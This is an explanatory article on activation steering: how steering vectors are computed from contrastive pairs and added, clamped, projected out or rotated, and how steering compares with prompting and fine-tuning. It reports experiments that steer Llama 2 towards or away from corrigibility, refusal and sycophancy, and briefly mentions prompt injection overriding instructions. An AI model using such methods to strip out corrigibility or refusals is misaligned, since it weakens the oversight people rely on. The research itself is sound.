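# Steering language models by editing their activations

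## What does it mean to edit a model's activations?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots and coding assistants produce their answers by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by rewording its instructions or by training it further, which alters its stored parameters. Steering instead adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the activations partway through the calculation, without changing the instructions or parameters. Ideally, the vector corresponds to some property of the output, such as truthfulness, a friendly tone or the security of generated code.

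The literature is young and has grown fast. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 130 papers for their survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, and noted that over 100 had come out within a single year.

### From a token to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer operates on tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The model begins by replacing each token with its embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned during training. The embedding is the same wherever the token occurs. In Barolo's example, the word "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about a deposit,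 but by the end of processing the two occurrences have very different vectors.

The layers in between make the difference. Small models have about a dozen and the largest more than a hundred. At each token position the model carries a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a layer performs two additions on the stream x:

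x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

Attention moves information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads in parallel, and each head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. To update the current token, the head scores every token so far by taking the dot product of the current token's query with that token's key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key vector to keep them in a workable range, and the softmax function then turns them into positive shares that sum to one. The head averages the value vectors according to those shares, and a fourth matrix converts the average into a vector that can be added to the stream. In "I deposited money at the bank", a head might give "money" a large share when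 updating "bank", which would add some financial information to the stream at that position.

The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It expands the stream into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and projects the result back down. According to Barolo, these layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters. Ferrando and colleagues report one interpretation of the layers as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the stream and the second supplies the vector to add when a pattern appears.

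After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

Attention for a new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens, but not their queries. Those keys and values do not change, so the program stores them in a key-value cache instead of wastefully recomputing them for each new token. As *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes, the model processes the whole prompt in a single pass, which fills the cache, and then adds one key-value pair for each token it generates.

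Keys and values are computed from the residual stream, so an edit to the stream at one position also changes the keys and values that later layers cache for that position. Every subsequent token attends to those altered entries, so an edit at the prompt's tokens can keep affecting the answer even if the program adds nothing while the model writes it. SVEN, a method for secure code generation that writers often class as activation steering, trains extra key-value vectors for the model to attend to instead of adding a fixed vector to the stream.

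Every component only adds to the residual stream, so the stream's state at any layer equals the embedding plus the sum of all outputs up to that point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this by writing out the recursion. Steering adds one more term to that sum, a vector v multiplied by a strength α. This term has a direct effect when it reaches the final matrix, where it raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. It also has an indirect effect, because all the later heads and feed-forward layers take the altered stream as input and their outputs change too. These changes depend on the text as well as on v, so nobody can work them out from the vector alone.

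### Weights and activations

This calculation uses both weights and activations. The weights are the embeddings and matrices produced by training. They are fixed once training ends, so they are the same for every text. The activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text. They include the residual stream at each layer and position, the queries, keys and values, and the entries inside the feed-forward layers. Different texts produce different activations, and longer texts produce more of them. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) draws the same contrast in terms of memory, since all tokens share one set of parameters while the key-value cache grows with the length of the text.

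An edit to the activations affects only the run in which it happens, whereas a change to the weights affects every later run until someone undoes it. Wehner and colleagues list this as one advantage of editing activations, since an operator can use a single copy of the model and switch the edit on for one user and off for another, or vary its strength from request to request.

### Concepts as directions

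Adding one vector to a model's activations can change its behaviour in a recognisable way. One might reasonably expect garbled text instead, because each position has thousands of numbers and the edited activations still pass through dozens of layers. The usual explanation for why steering can work is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space, the space of all possible activation vectors.

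In the formulation of Barez and colleagues, a direction φ represents a concept linearly if two things hold. The dot product of φ with an activation h approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Suppose φ has length one. Then

φ · (h + αφ) = φ · h + α

so the edit raises the measurement by exactly α. That much is algebra and would be true of any direction, including a random one. The empirical content lies in the claim that the text changes along with the measurement.

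The idea is older than transformers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a recurrent network, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. Early on, it was unclear how far such regularities extended. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on the analogy tests of its day but below 30% on a larger benchmark published two years later.

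For a concept with clear opposites, Lee and colleagues take three predictions from Park and colleagues (2024). The differences between matched pairs ("king" and "queen", "actor" and "actress") should lie in a shared subspace. A linear probe, a classifier that uses only a weighted sum of the activation's entries, should be able to measure the concept, and adding a steering vector should modify it.

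Experiments support this for a fair number of concepts. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small transformer that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy in the fourth of seven layers. The model had represented the stones linearly all along, but by owner rather than by colour, which the researchers had tried first. The best-known intervention is from Templeton and colleagues, who in 2024 found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased the feature's activation, the model's output shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

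There are also counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and at least one study found numbers arranged along a spiral. Merullo and colleagues found linear structure for relations whose terms often occur together in the training data, such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. These results refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, but not the weak version, that some concepts are. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is too hard to refute, because any failure can be explained by saying that the concept isn't one of the "some". They propose making the claim about one feature at a time, for a stated model, layer and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, also from 2026, likewise calls the hypothesis "not one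 hypothesis but a family".

Lee and colleagues add that if a probe can read a concept from the activations, the information is there, but the rest of the network may not use it to produce its output. Only an intervention can test whether it does. This matters for steering because a direction may be excellent for detecting a property and useless for changing it. They also note that the mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the final layer, whereas experimenters mostly find the clearest directions, and the most effective interventions, in the middle of the network. One study of truthfulness, refusal and several other behaviours got its best results at layer 15 of 28. Why the middle layers work best is an open problem.

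A related conjecture, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. If so, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and steering along one will have the side effect of pushing slightly along others. Barez and colleagues regard superposition as unproven in large models and treat the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. That also seems the right way to approach the evidence on steering. A single vector has a decent chance of working across many texts when a concept is close to linear, but there is no particular reason to expect this for other concepts.

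### Steering and representation engineering

Activation steering means editing a model's activations while it runs. Representation engineering is the wider practice of finding where a model represents a concept and using that knowledge to monitor or control the model. Some researchers use the terms interchangeably. Wehner and colleagues prefer the broader term because researchers can also control a model by changing its weights. In one of their examples, a researcher records a model's activations when it is told to be honest and when it is told to lie, and takes the difference as an honesty direction. The researcher then uses that direction to guide the training of a LoRA module, a set of small matrices added to the model's own. This counts as representation engineering even though nobody edits activations when the finished model runs. Their survey excludes soft prompts, which are trained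 vectors given to the model as if they were part of its input.

Both practices depend on access to the inside of the model. To add a vector to the stream at layer 15, someone has to run the model's code, stop at layer 15 and change the numbers. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) state in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* that interventions require this white-box access. They allow that some forms of reading, such as predicting a model's overall performance, work from outside, using only the model's responses. Most commercial interfaces only accept and return text, so only the company that runs such a model can insert a vector to steer it. Everyone else has to work with open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3 or Google's Gemma 3, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Most of the published evidence therefore comes from open-weight models.

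The term "steering vector" appears in the title of a 2022 paper by Subramani, Suresh and Peters, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition, which builds a direction from contrasting prompts, and Li and colleagues introduced Inference-Time Intervention, which targets truthfulness. Zou and colleagues named representation engineering the same year, and *REVEAL* (2026) summarises their framework as divided into representation reading and representation control. Rimsky and colleagues published Contrastive Activation Addition in 2024. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes this method as averaging activation differences over many positive and negative examples, whereas Turner and colleagues had contrasted individual prompts.

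### Weakness types and static analysers

Secure code generation is a useful test for methods of this kind because a program can check much of the result. Work on it often refers to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, that gives each type of weakness a number. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which a program inserts a user's input directly into a database command, allowing an attacker to add their own commands.

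A static analyser looks for such flaws in source code without running it. GitHub's CodeQL converts a program into a database and runs queries against it. A query for CWE-89 checks whether text from a user can reach a database command without first being made safe. Static analysers miss some flaws and flag some safe code, so a clean result means only that the queries found no match.

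## How is a steering vector found and applied?

To steer a model, an experimenter collects texts that do and do not show a behaviour, records the model's activations on them, and computes a direction from those activations. The experimenter then picks a layer and a strength, adds a vector in that direction while the model generates text, and checks the output, for example with a static analyser. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), described in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), is a good example of the whole procedure. Other writers cite the paper as Rimsky and colleagues because its first author has published under both surnames.

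### Contrastive pairs

Panickssery and colleagues steered two chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, towards or away from seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever they say) and corrigibility (accepting changes people want to make to the model). They used multiple-choice questions with two answers. One corrigibility question asks whether the model agrees to a change that would make it use more slang, with "yes" as answer A and "no" as answer B. They turned each question into two texts, one ending with the letter of the corrigible answer and one ending with the other letter. The texts in such a contrastive pair are identical up to the answer letter, so subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels most of what they share.

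If the corrigible answer were always A, the difference in activations would partly reflect the difference between the letters A and B, so Wehner and colleagues stress that the order of the answers should be random. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted their activations, the points always split by letter. From about a third of the way through the layers, they also split by behaviour. In the 7B model, the split for refusal appeared suddenly at layer 10. Such a plot is an easy way to check, before steering, that the pairs capture more than their letters.

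When the texts used to compute a vector are less closely matched, the vector can also capture other differences between them, such as topic. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. Each direction was the concept's mean activation minus the average over all the concepts, computed once from examples with a natural mix of topics and once from a set in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. With the lopsided set, the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 out of 2, and the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction (1 would mean they were parallel). Subtracting the topic component raised the score to 0.583, which shows that this component had caused the drop.

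The experimenter must also choose which token to record at. CAA uses the position of the answer letter, where the stream can contain information from the whole question and the answer. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) put each text into a template with a question about how much of a concept the text contains, and record at the template's last token. For behaviours such as honesty, they record at every token of the answer. Wehner and colleagues found that none of these positions was clearly best.

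### The mean difference

At each layer, CAA computes

v = mean(positive activations) − mean(negative activations)

and then steers by replacing an activation h with a shifted one:

h ← h + αv

Suppose that an activation had only two numbers. Two positive texts give (3, 1) and (2, 2), and their negative partners give (1, 1) and (0, 2). The means are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5), so v = (2, 0). The second number varies from text to text, but it does so equally in both groups and drops out. Now take a new text with h = (0.5, 1.5) and steer it with α = 1.5:

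(0.5, 1.5) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3.5, 1.5)

With α = 1, the activation would have landed exactly on the positive mean. At 1.5 it goes beyond any of the positive examples, whose first number is at most 3. To remove the direction instead, subtract the part of h that lies along v:

h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v = (0.5, 1.5) − ¼ × (2, 0) = (0, 1.5)

Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the mean difference is the best constant vector by one measure. If the same vector v is added to every negative activation, the average squared distance between the results and their positive partners is smallest when v is the mean difference. This holds for the same reason that the mean of a list of numbers has the smallest average squared distance to them. The theorem covers distances between activations, not what the model writes. It also covers only the average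 distance, so an individual activation may end up farther from its partner than it was. In the example, one vector fits every pair because they all differ by exactly (2, 0), but in real data the difference varies from pair to pair.

### Layer and strength

The recordings yield a separate vector for each layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer, with α set to 1 and −1. The effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. A vector computed at layer 13 also worked when they added it at other layers, and it worked better at some earlier ones. Its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the network has already used the relevant information.

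The comparison between layers was not quite fair, because vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth and Panickssery and colleagues kept each layer's steering vectors at their natural length instead of rescaling them all to one length. They acknowledge that the best multiplier may differ between layers and that they did not search for it. They also chose the layer using the same held-out questions on which they measured the effect, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are. Still, Im and Li also settled on layer 13 in their own tests on a 7B Llama chat model.

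How much a strength of 1.5 changes an activation depends on the length of v. CAA vectors for different behaviours differ in length, so Panickssery and colleagues rescaled them to a common length within each layer before multiplying by α. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, normalises its directions, and *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) scales its directions to length one. Xenos and colleagues also scale theirs to length one, then set the strength as a fraction of each activation's length, so that longer activations get a proportionally larger change.

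Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, use the standard deviation for this purpose. Their method, ITI, edits the outputs of individual attention heads, replacing a head's output z with

z + ασθ

Here θ is a vector of length one, and σ is the standard deviation of that head's outputs along θ. Some heads' outputs vary more than others, so a shift of 1 would be ten standard deviations in a head where σ is 0.1 but a fifth of a standard deviation in a head where σ is 5. Multiplying by σ makes α a number of standard deviations, so the same α can be used for all the heads. In the two-number example, the first numbers are 3, 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the shift of 3 was about 2.7 standard deviations. Li and colleagues settled on α = 15 for 48 heads, which moves those heads' outputs far outside their normal range.

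They had no theory for predicting the right value, so they found it by trial. They tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and mainly scored it by multiplying the truthfulness and informativeness of its answers. As α increased, this score rose and then fell, because the model increasingly answered "I have no comment", which is truthful but uninformative. Panickssery and colleagues also kept α small because larger values made the text worse. Xenos and colleagues chose the strength with the largest effect among those that kept fluency and relevance above 85%. Some newer methods vary the strength with the input.

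### Adding the vector and measuring the effect

CAA adds αv at every position after the user's prompt, so it repeats the edit for each new token. In one demonstration, Panickssery and colleagues told the 7B model that people should eat only dessert and asked what it thought. With the sycophancy vector at α = 2, the reply called this a great idea. At α = −2, it advised against the diet because of the sugar, calories and fat.

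They measured the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour on 50 new multiple-choice questions per behaviour. They also had GPT-4 score free-form answers, since a vector built from answer letters might affect only the choice of letter. On the multiple-choice questions, the probability of the corrigible answer in the 13B model was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. For refusal, the corresponding figures were 0.78, 0.86 and 0.56. Sycophancy changed little, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Adding the sycophancy vector thus made the sycophantic answer slightly less likely, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that CAA consistently steers all seven behaviours. These figures come from layer 13, just short of the best layers for the larger model, which may be part of the reason.

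### Other sources of a direction

The mean difference needs examples of both kinds and assumes that the behaviour shows up as a shift between their averages. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, can work without labels. Zou and colleagues apply it to differences between activations and call the first component a reading vector. They report that 5 to 128 texts are typically enough.

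PCA relies on the concept being the main thing that varies. If the second numbers in the example are multiplied by ten, the positive activations become (3, 10) and (2, 20) and the negative ones become (1, 10) and (0, 20). The mean difference is still (2, 0), but the direction of greatest variance across the four activations is 84 degrees away from it. Steering along that direction would mostly change the second number, which is unrelated to the behaviour. Im and Li found a similar result in real activations for corrigibility, where the PCA vectors were nearly at right angles to the direction in which the positive and negative examples differed.

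Subtracting each negative activation from its positive partner removes this shared variation, but PCA then subtracts the mean of the differences, which is v itself. In the example both differences are (2, 0), so nothing is left to analyse. For behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The inputs become (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the greatest variance lies along v again. Im and Li's formula for the method omits these reversals, which may account for some of the poor results they report for it. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers a version that centres each pair on its own midpoint, which has the same effect as reversing signs. A principal component also has no preferred end, so PCA needs a few labels to determine which direction means "more" of the behaviour. EasySteer checks which class scores higher along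 the component and flips the vector if necessary.

The weights of a linear probe can also serve as a steering vector. Training the probe requires labelled examples, but they need not be paired. Im and Li point out that this vector may have roughly the right direction but the wrong length, because training a classifier does not measure how far apart the classes are. ITI uses probes to choose which attention heads to steer. Li and colleagues also tested steering with the probe weights, but they got better results from the mean difference and used it by default. Surveys, including the one by Wehner and colleagues, nevertheless often describe ITI as steering with probe weights.

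Im and Li compared four of these vectors at layer 13 on seven behaviours, choosing the strength separately for each method. On average across the behaviours, the steered model picked the intended answer on 75% of two-choice questions with the mean difference, 57% with probe weights and 53% with either form of PCA. Wehner and colleagues counted seven papers that compared ways of computing a direction from recorded activations, and the mean difference performed best in six. PCA can do better than the mean difference when it is applied to the activations of the target class alone and several components are kept. Xenos and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, where PCA scored 81.2 for personality traits and the mean difference 77.2. For emotions, the scores were 63.1 and 61.9.

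Sparse autoencoders find directions without anyone choosing a behaviour first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts activations into a much longer vector, in which only a few entries are active at a time, and then reconstructs the original activations from that vector. Each entry is a feature with its own direction in activation space. Training requires a large collection of unlabelled activations, and afterwards someone has to work out what the features mean, usually by looking at the texts that activate them most. Wehner and colleagues note that the wanted concept, such as honesty, may not be among the features, and that the contexts that activate a feature do not always predict how it affects the output. On AxBench, these features steered less well than mean differences but better than directions from probes or PCA.

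Experimenters can also train a vector directly, without recording activations. They freeze the model's weights, add v at some layer, and use gradient descent to adjust v until the desired outputs become more likely. This requires examples of good outputs, and often bad ones, and takes considerably more computation because every step includes a backward pass through the network. But it assumes only that some constant shift produces the right text, not that the vector represents anything. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues trained a separate vector for each target sentence, and those vectors did not transfer to other inputs. A later method, Bi-directional Preference Optimization, trains one vector on a whole dataset so that adding it makes the preferred answers more likely and subtracting it makes the rejected ones more likely. Papers that propose trained vectors usually report that they outperform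 vectors from recorded activations, but Wehner and colleagues found only two comparisons that they considered unbiased. Vectors from recorded activations did better in the one on sentiment, and trained vectors did better in the one on concrete topics.

All these vectors are the same for every input. Zou and colleagues also computed a new vector for each input by running the model on it twice, once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, and taking the difference in activations. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the 13B Llama 2 model's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 42.4% with a fixed reading vector and to 54.0% with these contrast vectors. The contrast vectors required more than three times the computation for each answer.

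### Addition, removal, clamping and rotation

Addition is one of several ways to use a steering direction. The table compares the effects of four of them on an activation at the example's negative mean and on one at its positive mean. In the table, u is the vector v scaled to length one, so u = (1, 0).

| Operation | Formula | (0.5, 1.5) becomes | (2.5, 1.5) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = 1.5 | h + αv | (3.5, 1.5) | (5.5, 1.5) |
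| Removal by projection | h − (h · u)u | (0, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) |
| Clamping to c = 2.5 | h − (h · u)u + cu | (2.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| Rotation to 30° from u | same length, new angle | (1.37, 0.79) | (2.52, 1.46) |

Adding a steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, even if the activation already shows the behaviour. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats this as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition (CAA), since the coefficient α alone does not determine how strongly the steered model shows the behaviour. Clamping instead sets the activation's component along the vector to a chosen value, whatever it was before. It suits the features of a sparse autoencoder. One converts the activation into features, sets one of them and converts the result back, although the imperfect reconstruction reduces the model's general ability somewhat.

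Removal means clamping to zero, but the behaviour is not necessarily absent at zero. In the example, the first number averages 0.5 for the negative texts, so removal pushes an activation below what is normal for texts without the behaviour. One of the methods in *SteeringSafety* therefore uses the mean of the negative class as its baseline instead of zero.

Rotation changes an activation's direction but keeps its length. The argument for it is that addition can make activations much longer than those the later layers normally receive. The three rotation methods listed in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) are Spherical Steering, Dang and Ngo's Selective Steering, and *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a fixed two-dimensional plane. Angular Steering had little effect in tests by Xenos and colleagues. On emotions in Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 18.1, compared with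 16.5 for the unsteered model and 58.6 for the mean difference. This is weak evidence against the technique, because they used it as a baseline for a method of their own.

There is no agreed ranking of the operations. Wehner and colleagues cite one study in which projection outperformed addition and another in which addition was more effective but harmed the model's abilities more.

### Heads, layers and positions

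CAA edits the whole residual stream at one layer, while ITI edits only selected heads. To select them, Li and colleagues trained a probe on the output of every head, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA labelled true or false. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, for the 18th head of layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time. The researchers ranked the heads by probe accuracy and edited the top ones. Editing the selected heads raised LLaMA-7B's combined truthfulness and informativeness score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while editing every head raised it only to 35.4%, using the best editing strength for each. Researchers can also rank heads by how editing them changes the output, which can give a different list.

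Steering several layers is more complicated because each edit affects the layers after it. An edit at layer 10 changes the activations that reach layer 11, so a contrast vector computed beforehand for layer 11 no longer matches those activations. Zou and colleagues therefore work upwards, recomputing each layer's vector after editing the layer before it. Wehner and colleagues report a general belief that steering many layers is more effective and more damaging than steering one, but they knew of no experiment that had shown this.

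The methods also differ in which tokens they act on. ITI and CAA act on every token the model generates. The older Activation Addition, introduced in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner and colleagues, 2023), needs as few as two example texts and adds its vector at only some positions. Its effect persists through the key-value cache but fades over a long answer. In the studies that Wehner and colleagues reviewed, steering at every step was more effective overall, but steering only at the first token did less harm to the text. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that steering at a few well-chosen positions would give a better balance than steering at all of them, but left this for future work.

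### Why prediction is not control

A probe that detects a property accurately often makes a disappointing steering vector, and one reason is geometric. In the original two-number example, the weights (1, 1) separate the classes perfectly, since both positive activations score 4 and both negative ones score 2. The weights (1, 0), which point along v, also separate the classes, but the scores vary within each class, with 3 and 2 for the positives and 1 and 0 for the negatives. A classifier trained to separate the classes as cleanly as possible will therefore use (1, 1), which is at 45 degrees to the actual difference between the classes. These weights are better for detection but worse for steering, because adding them changes the second number as much as the first, even though the second number has the same average in both classes.

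*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) explains when the conflict disappears. If the spread within each class is the same in all directions, the mean difference points the same way as the best linear discriminant, the direction that separates the class means most relative to that spread. The example doesn't meet this condition, because a higher first number goes with a lower second number within each class. The paper also describes a case where the mean difference itself fails. If two classes have the same average along some direction but vary along it by different amounts, subtracting the means finds no difference in that direction.

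Li and colleagues compared different steering directions on LLaMA-7B, using the best strength for each. The score was 30.5% without any edit, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with probe weights and 42.3% with mean differences. Although the probes were trained to tell true answers from false ones, their weights improved the score by only about a third as much as mean differences did.

The other reason, given by Lee and colleagues, is that the rest of the network may not use the information a probe can read. A direction may also track the right information too late in the network to steer the output. In CAA, the positive and negative examples become separable about a third of the way through the layers, but an edit to the residual stream loses most of its effect around layer 17 of the 7B model. A detector can still work in those late layers, even though adding a vector there has little effect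 on the output.

Zou and colleagues treat prediction as the weakest of four kinds of evidence about a direction. Manipulation tests whether adding or subtracting the direction changes the output as expected. Termination tests whether removing it lowers performance, and recovery tests whether putting it back after removing the concept completely restores performance. They ran one manipulation test on a direction for utility, meaning how desirable a situation is. They cut 250 short scenarios off in the middle, had the 13B Llama 2 model continue each one with the direction added and again with it subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to check whether adding the direction produced the more positive continuation.

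## How does steering differ from prompting and from changing the weights?

Someone who wants a model to write more secure code could put an instruction in the prompt, add a steering vector while the model runs, or fine-tune the model on examples of secure code. Yan and Yao (2026) tried all three on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*.

For prompting, the researchers added a ready-made list of pitfalls for the relevant weakness type. For steering, they had the model write ten answers to each coding task, labelled the answers with CodeQL, and paired safe answers with vulnerable ones, which gave them 393 to 1,723 pairs for each of five weakness types. For fine-tuning, they trained all the model's weights on 5,000 safe and correct programs, which took about 18 minutes on four A100 graphics processors.

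| | Prompting | Activation steering with a fixed vector | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text the model reads | Activations at chosen layers and positions | Stored weights, in full or through LoRA |
| What the change depends on | The instruction and the rest of the text, token by token | Nothing: every edited position gets the same shift | The activations that enter the changed weights |
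| Data | None, or a few examples | A few texts to thousands of pairs | Often thousands of examples |
| Computation beforehand | Almost none | Forward passes, plus a search for the layer and strength | Forward and backward passes |
| Access | A text interface | The inside of the running model | The weights, or a company's fine-tuning service |
| Extra cost per query | The instruction's tokens | Negligible | None for full fine-tuning or merged LoRA |
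| Removal | Delete the instruction | Set α to zero | Restore the old weights or detach the LoRA matrices |
| Teaching something new | Yes, but only while the information is in the prompt | Very little | Yes |

Steering does not always take much less work to set up than fine-tuning. Wehner and colleagues list low data needs and the absence of training among the advantages of representation engineering, and computing a mean difference requires only forward passes. But Yan and Yao also had to choose which attention heads to steer. For each weakness type, they switched off 256 heads one at a time and measured how this changed the model's preference for safe code over vulnerable code. They then tried several steering strengths and numbers of heads. Their method is training-free, as they say, but the search is a lot of work compared with an 18-minute training run.

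Steering adds very little computation once it is set up. Llama-3.1-8B performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, about two for each weight, and adding a vector at one layer takes 4,096 more. A 200-token instruction in the prompt takes as much computation to process as any other 200 tokens of input. The key-value cache can let the next query reuse the processed instruction, but every new token still has to attend to it.

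Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that some companies keep their models' weights private but let customers fine-tune the models. These customers don't have access to the activations, so they may be unable to steer a model they can fine-tune, even though steering seems like the smaller intervention.

Prompts and fine-tuning also have drawbacks that the table leaves out. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, mention that other text can override an instruction, as in prompt injection attacks, and that fine-tuning a model for one task can accidentally undo its safety training. Text cannot remove a steering vector, although it still affects how well the vector works.

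Steering is weakest at teaching a model something new. A vector for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, while the model has 8 billion weights, about two million times as many. A vector can still hold some information, since Subramani and colleagues trained separate vectors for individual target sentences. But a fixed vector adds the same shift whatever the question is, so it is poorly suited to storing a hundred new facts that each answer a different question. Steering mostly has to rely on what the later layers can already do.

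### A steering vector as a bias

Steering leaves the stored weights unchanged, but the same calculation can also be written as a change to the weights.

Many parts of a neural network multiply their input by a matrix and then add a fixed vector called a bias, which is also learned during training and counts as part of the weights. Let g stand for the entries inside a feed-forward layer and W for the matrix that converts them into an addition to the residual stream. With a bias b, the stream after the layer is

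x″ = x′ + Wg + b

Adding a steering vector at this point gives

x″ + αv = x′ + Wg + (b + αv)

The right-hand side describes an unsteered model whose bias is b + αv instead of b. Saving the model with this new bias gives exactly the same results as adding αv during every run. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this substitution to classify steering as "a special case of dynamic parameter update". "No weight change" therefore describes how the edit is stored, not a separate kind of computation.

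Editing activations is exactly equivalent to changing a bias only if the edit applies at every token with the same strength. Contrastive activation addition doesn't meet this condition because it adds its vector only after the prompt, while a bias also acts on the prompt itself.

When Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", they are referring to the existing matrices, so they don't contradict the equivalence. A matrix maps zero to zero, so it cannot supply a constant. Llama models have no biases in these layers, so a developer would first have to add one to the program, with 4,096 entries that start at zero. This is a small change, but a file that contains only the original matrices has no place for the bias.

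Removing a direction is different, because it does fit into the existing matrices. If u is the direction scaled to length one, the new matrix is

W′ = W − uuᵀW

and its output is Wg − (u · Wg)u, which is the old output without its component along u. In the two-number example from the previous section, u was (1, 0), so this edit would set the first row of W to zero and the matrix could no longer write anything to the first number. A developer who edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the embeddings, gets the same result as one who projects the direction out at every layer, with no extra cost when the model runs.

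Glass and colleagues also use the opposite edit, W + a·uuᵀW, which multiplies the component of a matrix's output along u by 1 + a. If that component is zero, the edit has no effect. Adding αv shifts the residual stream along the direction in either case, so it can introduce a behaviour even when there is nothing to amplify.

### LoRA and strength that depends on the input

LoRA changes a matrix W by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which training adjusts while W stays fixed. For an input x, the output therefore changes by BAx. The rank is the number of columns in B. At rank one, B is a single column p and A is a single row q, so

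BAx = (q · x)p

The update always shifts the output along p, but the size and sign of the shift depend on x. Suppose p is (2, 0), the steering vector from the earlier example, and q is (0, 1). The shift is then (2, 0) for the input (3, 1), zero for (3, 0), and (−4, 0) for (3, −2). Steering with α = 1 would add (2, 0) to the output in all three cases.

A rank-one LoRA update is a steering vector plus a second vector that sets its strength for each input. A higher-rank update combines several directions, each with its own strength, so the direction of the total shift can also vary with the input. The matrix that combines the attention heads in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. A rank-one update to it has 8,192 numbers and a rank-eight update has 65,536, compared with 4,096 for a steering vector.

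You can always describe fine-tuning as an edit to the activations. At any given layer, the edit is the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original model's, with both models run on the same text. Adding this difference to the original model's activations gives the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the difference an oracle in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. It is generally different for every token, so the practical question is whether a simple function can approximate it.

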